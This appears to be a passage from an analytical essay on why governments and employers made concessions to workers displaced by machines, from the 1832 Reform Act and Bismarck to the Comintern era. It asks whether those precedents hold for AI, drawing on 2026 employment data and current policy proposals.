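The model implies, surprisingly, that a well-organised working class may get welfare sooner and political power later. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and introduced social insurance decades before it became a democracy. But Germany fits the model only loosely, because most German men could already vote for the Reichstag, and Bismarck's insurance was a permanent law, not a payment that stopped when unrest subsided.

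Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is the most famous example, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming "to preserve, and not to overthrow". But the Act raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote, and two years later the new Parliament cut poor relief. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority gives them no guarantee, though Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reforms like this one.

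The Reform Act of 1867 fits better. It followed a slump and riots in Hyde Park, and it made workers the majority of voters in every urban constituency. Some historians think Disraeli's Conservatives passed it to win working-class votes. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that it enlarged the electorate by 145% in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. The party lost the next election. That makes vote-winning a less likely motive, though the Conservatives may have misjudged how the new voters would vote.

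Redistribution increased afterwards. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But the First World War came in between, so the vote can't explain all of the increase.

### Riots and the vote on reform

The Swing riots allow a more direct test, because most of them took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill. The Whigs and a few Radicals, who supported the bill, increased their average share of a constituency's seats from 42.9% to 56.6%.

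In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Allowing for earlier results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. They calculated that the riots raised the average share to 48.1%. They describe that rise as about half of the actual increase, but it is closer to two-fifths.

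Riots may have been more common in places that were already moving towards reform or away from it. To address this, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travelling distance to Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots began near there and spread along the main roads. This gives an effect of about 2.5 points per riot. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the implied effect is 24 points, well above the total increase. The estimate is probably too high, but its direction seems secure, because the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election and riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference in 1831.

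Members of Parliament reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the vote of 22 March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 to 301. Rural violence in an MP's county had no effect on his vote, but urban violence did seem to matter. If 10,000 more people took part in it, the MP was 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill. But when Aidt and Franck tested violence together with petitions and peaceful meetings about reform, only the petitions and meetings still had a clear effect. Self-interest mattered too, since MPs for county seats, whose landowners stood to gain influence, were 27 points more likely to vote yes.

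Together, the two studies suggest that fear helped the bill when voters elected MPs, and that peaceful campaigning did more when MPs voted on it. This may be because many MPs spent the winter away from the countryside, while voters in small market towns lived near the burning haystacks. Neither study tests how the bill passed the House of Lords.

Treisman (2020) raises a broader challenge in *Democracy by mistake*, doubting that most rulers choose democracy at all. He reviewed 316 episodes of democratization since 1800 and found that theories in which rulers choose it deliberately, including from fear of revolution, fit at most about a third of them. Rulers' mistakes, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win, probably contributed in more than two-thirds. He also cites a study by David Art that found significant evidence for the fear of revolution in only two of 16 Western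 cases.

These counts rely on one scholar's reading of rulers' motives, and the same reform can be both a concession and a mistake, since a ruler trying to calm a revolt may give up far more than he intended. Still, Treisman's results are a good reason not to assume that a reform after a riot was a calculated response to it.

### Social policy after the Russian Revolution

The vote helps workers indirectly at best. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) ask whether fear of revolution also produced social policy directly. They look at the years after 1917, when the Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia and were encouraging workers elsewhere to do the same.

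Norway's parliament voted down an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915. In 1919 radicals controlled the Labour Party, which joined the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for spreading revolution. Parliament passed an eight-hour law that year. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, quote the leader of the main employers' federation, who said the federation would once have answered such demands "with all the means at our disposal". The Conservative prime minister expected civil war in 1920 and set out who should take over if a coup removed his government.

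This is unusually good evidence of motive, because people who had opposed the reforms explained why they had changed their minds. When the fear faded around 1923, the laws already in force survived, but politicians dropped the reforms they had promised and not yet passed. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict the broken promises. The surviving laws are harder for it to explain, because they suggest that an ordinary law can last without a transfer of power. However, Norway is not a clean test of this, because in 1919 it also changed an electoral system that had kept socialists under-represented.

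Rasmussen and Knutsen chose Norway partly because they could read its archives and partly because they expected to find strong fear there. The Norwegian case can therefore show how fear leads to reform, but not how often it does.

The study compared countries by whether Moscow had invited a radical organisation there to help found the Comintern in January 1919. From then until 1925, the legal working week fell by about 11 hours more in countries with an invited organisation than in others. When the invitations were assigned to various earlier years as a check, the effect disappeared. Industrial workers in the invited countries also gained access to roughly one and a half to two and a half more types of welfare programme, out of a possible five, than those elsewhere.

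The average legal limit in the data was 71.2 hours, close to the maximum of 72, so the 11-hour estimate probably reflects countries that went from almost no limit to a week of about 48 hours. With the strictest controls, *Reforming to Survive* finds no statistically significant effect outside Europe.

A deeper problem is that Moscow invited groups from countries where radical workers were already strong. Rasmussen and Knutsen found an even larger effect when they predicted the invitations from support for a radical socialist declaration of 1915. But support for the declaration also reflects how radical a country's workers were, so this method can't fully separate the effect of employers' fear from that of workers' strength. A Norwegian socialist MP linked reform to workers' pressure in 1919, complaining that parliament had refused the eight-hour day as long as workers put no major force behind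 it.

Fear can also lead to repression. In 1812 the British government used troops and the death penalty against the Luddites, and the Swing riots later helped convince ministers that poor relief was too generous. Rasmussen and Knutsen argue that Norway's elites combined repression with reforms meant to strengthen the moderate wing of the labour movement. This is plausible for Norway, but in Britain the framework knitters lobbied peacefully for a law in 1812 and did not get one.

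### Unions and votes

Unlike an employer's capital, a worker's unsold labour cannot be saved for later. Workers' main advantage is their numbers, which help only if they organise. The power resources approach, which Korpi (2006) defends in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, is based on these points. On this view, governments redistribute more where unions and left-wing parties are strong, and they do so despite employers' resistance.

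Evelyne Huber and John Stephens provided much of the evidence in a 2001 book on rich democracies after the Second World War. They found that welfare states were more generous where social democratic or Christian democratic parties had governed for a long time. The Christian democratic result complicates the theory, because those parties also depended on middle-class and religious voters.

The approach fits Sweden well, and also Britain between 1867 and 1875, when both main parties sought the support of urban workers who had just gained the vote, and Parliament legalised their unions. It also helps explain why the handloom weavers failed to win concessions, since most had no vote and little bargaining power.

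The theory is weaker at explaining how reforms began. Parliament limited factory hours in 1833 and 1847, when hardly any mill workers could vote. Bismarck introduced health insurance while most German unions were illegal. When Britain adopted unemployment insurance in 1911, Labour had only about 40 of the 670 seats in the Commons. Supporters can reasonably reply that these governments were worried about workers' future strength, but this makes the theory hard to distinguish from the explanation that governments feared revolt.

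A strong labour movement does not necessarily help displaced workers. Union leaders answer to their members, and people who lose their trade often stop being members. American union leaders gave the 1962 training act a low priority, and the miners' fund withdrew medical cover from the long-term unemployed. Total welfare spending can hide such gaps in support. Esping-Andersen argues in *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State* that spending totals are no longer an adequate way to compare welfare states, which differ in kind as well as size.

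### Employers' interests

Some employers wanted social insurance. In a 2003 book on business and social insurance, the political scientist Isabela Mares argues that a firm's attitude depended on its size, its need for skilled workers and the risks its workers faced. Large firms in dangerous industries stood to gain from sharing the cost of accidents with others. Louis Baare, who ran a steel company in Bochum, wrote an early proposal for Germany's accident insurance. Firms that needed specialised skills could also benefit, because people are more willing to learn a trade that may disappear when they can count on some income if it does.

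Peter Swenson made a related argument about Sweden and the United States in 2002. One of his examples is Swedish employers' support for central wage bargaining. In the United States, some firms already gave their workers benefits, and a national law would impose similar costs on their lower-cost competitors. Swenson thinks the Social Security Act's drafters expected many employers to accept it once it was in force.

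Korpi replied that employers had often opposed the welfare state, sometimes consented to it, and very rarely pushed for it. A company that expects a law to pass will try to shape it instead of blocking it, so its public support is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely. Norwegian employers accepted the eight-hour day in 1919, for example, but this does not show that they wanted it in 1915.

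The best test of whether employers wanted a measure is whether they asked for it before anyone threatened them with something worse. By this test, Baare's proposal is only moderately good evidence, since an 1871 law had already made employers liable for some accidents. The West Coast shipping companies had wanted to change the docks' work rules for years, but they wanted the change so that they could use machinery, and they paid the $29 million to get it.

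Employers' interests explain the design of these laws better than their existence. They help explain why German accident insurance spread costs across an industry, and why many laws survived once companies had adapted to them. They don't explain why most mill owners in 1833 were hostile or ambivalent. Employers who need skilled workers have a reason to insure the people they want to keep or hire, but much less reason to pay those whose skills they no longer need.

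### War and taxes on the rich

In their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, which covers two centuries and 20 countries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments raised top tax rates sharply during wars that needed mass armies, especially the two world wars. The top rate of American federal income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. They argue that when the government conscripts poor men to fight while the rich profit from wartime demand, voters accept that it is fair for the rich to pay more.

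They also found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich. This finding is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which poorer voters choose high taxes as soon as they can.

War also contributed to some concessions to workers. In November 1918 the British government began paying a temporary benefit to unemployed ex-soldiers and civilians, and two years later it extended unemployment insurance to most manual workers. American unions grew quickly during the Second World War, partly because of rules for defence contracts.

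But Germany created social insurance in peacetime, as the United States did in 1935, and Sweden stayed out of both world wars. Britain raised a large army and introduced an income tax to fight Napoleon, but Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage during the war and abolished the tax in 1816. When Rasmussen and Knutsen also allowed for the share of each country's population in the armed forces, their estimate of the fall in working hours shrank only from 10.8 to 10.0, and military service itself had no clear effect.

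Taxing the rich and helping displaced workers are also different decisions. A wartime tax mostly pays for the war. It may let a government spend more afterwards, but politicians still have to decide who gets the money.

### The reforms that failed

Historians have written far more about the Reform Act than about the failed bill to regulate framework knitting. This imbalance can make any explanation of concessions look stronger than it is. Suppose that unrest came before eight out of ten famous reforms, but also before 40 out of 50 refusals. Someone who studied only the reforms might conclude that unrest led to concessions, even though it was equally common before refusals.

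Governments rejected many proposals in the eight cases, including a tax on spinning machines in 1780, a minimum wage for weavers, an American thirty-hour week in 1933 and Nixon's family income plan. Some of these rejections came during serious unrest. Parliament turned down the framework knitters in the same year that Luddites attacked mills, and the thirty-hour bill failed during the worst of the Depression.

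Aidt and Franck's studies partly avoid the problem because they include MPs who voted no and constituencies that did not turn to the reformers. Rasmussen and Knutsen include countries that did not shorten the working week. Treisman looked only at successful democratisations and acknowledges that this limits what he can say about causes.

### Who the concessions were for

We cannot tell from a government's motives whether it helped the people machines had displaced. Labourers who had lost their winter threshing work rioted in 1830, but Parliament gave the vote to householders and tenant farmers. Bismarck was worried about factory workers who voted socialist, so he insured people with jobs. Kersting found that the insurance increased the socialist vote, the opposite of what Bismarck wanted. Congress responded to the Depression and the strikes of 1934 but left out sharecroppers, who had almost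 no influence over the Southern Democrats on its main committees.

In these cases, governments and employers helped people who could cause trouble or whose votes or labour they needed. Displaced workers usually became less useful to employers when they lost their work. They did best when they belonged to a group that still had power, as the registered dockworkers did.

The group can be much larger than a single trade, as it was in Sweden. LO represented workers at both closing and expanding firms, so its leaders had a reason to care about both. A union representing only workers at the expanding firms could have accepted the higher wages and left everyone else to find work on their own.

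## Whether the precedents apply to AI

AI may eventually do far more of people's work than any earlier machine did, and employers and politicians could then have less reason to make concessions to workers. People who disagree about what will happen draw different conclusions from much the same history.

### Three readings of the history

Optimists expect AI to follow the usual course. Companies take decades to reorganise around a new machine, as AT&T did with dial telephones, so workers have time to adjust. Cheaper products raise demand, and new kinds of work appear. Most young women who would have become telephone operators, for example, found other jobs. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, takes this view in *AI and the Labor Market* and argues that any effect of AI on American employment so far has probably been positive.

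Acemoglu and Johnson accept that machines eventually made Britain richer but emphasise that many workers did not live to benefit. A summary of their work, MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, argues that new technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks or more demand for related work, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Schneider's research on hand spinners supports the view that recovery was slow, since women in many English villages still lacked regular work sixty years after the first spinning machines. On this reading, policy and bargaining power determine how long the losses last and who bears them.

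The evidence that the losses lasted is stronger than the evidence about their cause. The MIT summary attributes the collapse in weavers' pay by 1820 to the power loom, although few power looms were running by then. Both readings can be true, because a country can gain in the long run while one generation loses.

A third group doubts that the precedents apply at all. In every earlier case, owners and governments still needed most people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If AI ended that need, it might also end their reasons for making concessions.

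### The argument from lost leverage

The fullest version of this argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It does not require AI systems to rebel or seek power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they cannot run without human work.
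2. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them can spend because they earn wages.
3. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all mental work. Companies that keep their human staff lose to companies that don't, so wages shrink as a share of income.
4. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI profits and use AI in place of officials, police and soldiers. They have less reason to educate people or keep them content, and less to fear from protesters or from soldiers who refuse orders.
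5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics, which weakens people's position further. Elections may continue but matter less.

The fourth step has a historical basis. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes and military service. They also point to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so can ignore their citizens.

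In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base most of their case on rentier states. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power, and that AI would weaken both reasons.

Drago and Laine's most useful comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine accept one explanation, that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services. They doubt the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones.

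Drago and Laine also suggest treating the source of a government's revenue as a warning sign. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and they expect other countries' revenue to look more like this as AI replaces workers. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so the source of revenue can't be a reliable sign on its own.

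The earlier cases only partly support the argument. Bismarck and the West Coast shipping companies helped people who had leverage, but English parishes also supported widows and old people whom nobody was going to employ. People without leverage have sometimes received enough to live on, but rarely a share of the income from the machines.

### Votes, taxes and work that stays human

Handloom weavers could not vote, whereas nearly all adults in today's democracies can. Drago and Laine concede that this matters, citing a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that won it. Pensioners are another encouraging example, since they have no labour to withhold but still receive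 large payments.

These examples test only part of the argument. Norway's oil gave the government another source of money, but Norwegians still did the country's work and staffed its army. Pensioners live among workers who expect to draw a pension themselves. No country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is needed, so there is no precedent for what voters could keep in that situation.

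Another reply is that governments can tax capital instead of wages. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) discusses taxes on consumption, on the most profitable companies and on AI use. It warns that a large shift of income towards capital could cut government revenue by 10% or more under current rules, which tax wages more heavily than capital.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that, even if such taxes worked, people who live on government payments would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens might fall behind its rivals. The link Scheve and Stasavage found between mass armies and taxes on the rich is another reason for concern, because governments would need fewer soldiers if machines did the fighting.

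People may also keep some jobs, which AI Frontiers expects to be mainly those that need personal contact or physical presence, or that customers prefer a person to do. Using teachers as an example, Drago and Laine respond that even if parents always want human teachers, someone has to pay for the schools, and a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to do so. This objection is weaker in a democracy, where parents can vote for schools whether or not the schools make money. The argument that some work will stay human therefore depends a good deal on the argument about votes.

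All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for much of their work, workers would keep some of their leverage.

### Employment by late 2026

The United States had no mass unemployment by the end of 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4% in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but over three months they had added an average of 47,000 a month. The economist Dean Baker thought that pace was enough to keep unemployment from rising, because there was almost no net immigration.

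Young people in some occupations had done much worse. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up.

| Annual change in employment, November 2022 to April 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
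| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over those 41 months, the figures for young workers compound to a fall of about 12% in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19% in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using data up to June 2026, and found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, and mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

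The fall in employment may have other causes. The think tank EIG (2026) points out that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It argues that this slowdown in hiring led to the later fall in employment. The Stanford round-up cites a study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. In Denmark, researchers found similar patterns by age, but these did not depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and they do not present it as proof that AI is the cause.

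The 2022 hiring slowdown explains the start of the gap better than it explains why the gap was still widening four years later. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This need not contradict the payroll data, because graduates who can't get a job exposed to AI may take another kind. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. It rose because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they lost jobs faster. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed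 occupations, so AI cannot explain the whole fall.

The largest estimate, of jobs that never appeared, comes from a November report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report's researchers calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

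AI may so far have hurt people entering the workforce more than those already in jobs, as robots did in Germany. By contrast, the automation of telephone exchanges hurt existing operators more than new entrants. Most compensation schemes are designed for people who have lost a job. Someone who has never been hired usually has no redundancy pay, unemployment insurance or union.

### How AI differs from earlier machines

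So far, AI has spread faster than it has displaced people. Power looms and dial telephones each needed decades to take over. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that electricity also took decades to spread and that AI is spreading much faster, although the difficulty of reorganising companies has mostly held back job losses. The Stanford round-up reports widespread use by firms in four countries, though some recent surveys show workers using AI less. Yale's Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of American jobs since ChatGPT with those of the personal computer and internet eras and found little sign of a measurable effect, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*.

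However, low unemployment in November 2026 is weak evidence about how many jobs automation will eliminate in the next downturn. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. New laws to help displaced workers have usually come so late that AI could displace workers before Congress acts, even if it spreads no faster than earlier technologies.

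AI differs more clearly from earlier machines in breadth. Earlier machines usually replaced one trade at a time and left others open, whereas AI can do parts of many office jobs at once, including the secretarial work that many young women took up when telephone operating disappeared. In Stanford's sample, 66% of workers are in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, but exposed workers will not necessarily be replaced, and the sample is not representative of the whole country. White-collar workers also still had other jobs to move to. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 between April 2023 and late 2026, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

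Whether people will do the new tasks is harder to know. Take again the invented employer whose machine cut 100 jobs to 50, before new tasks added 60. If machines do a fraction *a* of the new tasks, then

jobs = 50 + 60(1 − *a*).

Once *a* is above one-sixth, there are fewer jobs than at the start. More new tasks could make up for this, but only if people do enough of them.

AI had created some new jobs by 2026. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 6% said they had got a job since 2023 that did not exist before AI, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI. Those percentages represent only about 75 and 38 people, and the second figure leaves out anyone an employer decided not to hire because of AI. One of the survey's examples of a new job was labelling data for AI systems, which AI may learn to do itself.

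Good results for workers now would not settle whether the precedents apply to AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and machines make them more productive, but collapse before automation is complete. The optimistic and pessimistic accounts would therefore both predict rising wages for some years.

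Striking still gives workers leverage where employers cannot quickly replace them. East Coast dockworkers kept their ban on fully automated terminals in 2025, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a long strike in 2023. But fewer than 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found in 2024 that the jobs most exposed to AI were the least likely to be unionised. Call-centre workers are in much the same position as telephone operators were in 1925. The engineers and construction workers who build data centres probably have more leverage, since Brookings describes an acute shortage of them, but they have no obvious reason to use it to help other workers.

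### Current proposals and their precedents

By mid-2026, American politicians, researchers and AI companies had proposed many ways to help. Nearly all have a precedent.

| Proposal | Earlier version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to retraining, in New Jersey bills | Training act of 1962 | Officials soon turned it towards people who had never had steady work |
| Wage insurance, which Anthropic supports | Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers over 50 | It raised earnings and covered its cost, but expired in 2022 |
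| Taxes on AI use or on firms that replace workers | Tax on spinning machines, 1780 | Parliament never adopted it |
| Public or personal stakes in AI companies | Sweden's wage-earner funds | Parliament passed a weak version in 1983, and a new government abolished it in 1991 |
| Basic income | Nixon's Family Assistance Plan | The House passed it in 1970, but it failed in the Senate |
| Limits on AI in union contracts | West Coast dock agreement, 1960 | Registered men received compensation; casual workers did not |
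| Public jobs in care and education | American public jobs of the 1970s | Congress abolished most of them under Reagan |
| Bans on AI in some professions, as in Illinois since 2025 | Ban on the gig mill | Parliament repealed it in 1809 |

Wage insurance has some of the best evidence behind it. AI Frontiers reports that the American scheme raised the chance of being employed by 8–17%. But the payment depends on a worker's old wage, so a graduate who has never earned a wage would get nothing.

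A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, also resembles the miners' charge on coal, because its revenue would not shrink when machines replaced workers. But the coal charge went into a fund for miners, while the government could spend the revenue from a token tax on anything. A fixed charge per token would also make up a larger share of what users pay as AI got cheaper.

Supporters of ownership stakes argue that shares are harder to take away than a yearly payment, which politicians can cut. The Swedish funds are a poor test of this because no individual owned any part of them. Anthropic's proposal of a capital account for every American would avoid that weakness, but AI Frontiers cites economists who think broad ownership would take several decades. Kulveit and colleagues would also object that people could grow rich on their shares while losing control over what governments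 and companies do.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers can demand more when employers have to compete for them. Unlike a basic income, these jobs would preserve some of workers' bargaining power, but only if employers could not later give the work to machines.

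Congress will probably start with more familiar measures. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua he expected them to propose job incentives and expand education and training. But according to AI Frontiers, it is still unclear which industries workers should retrain for.
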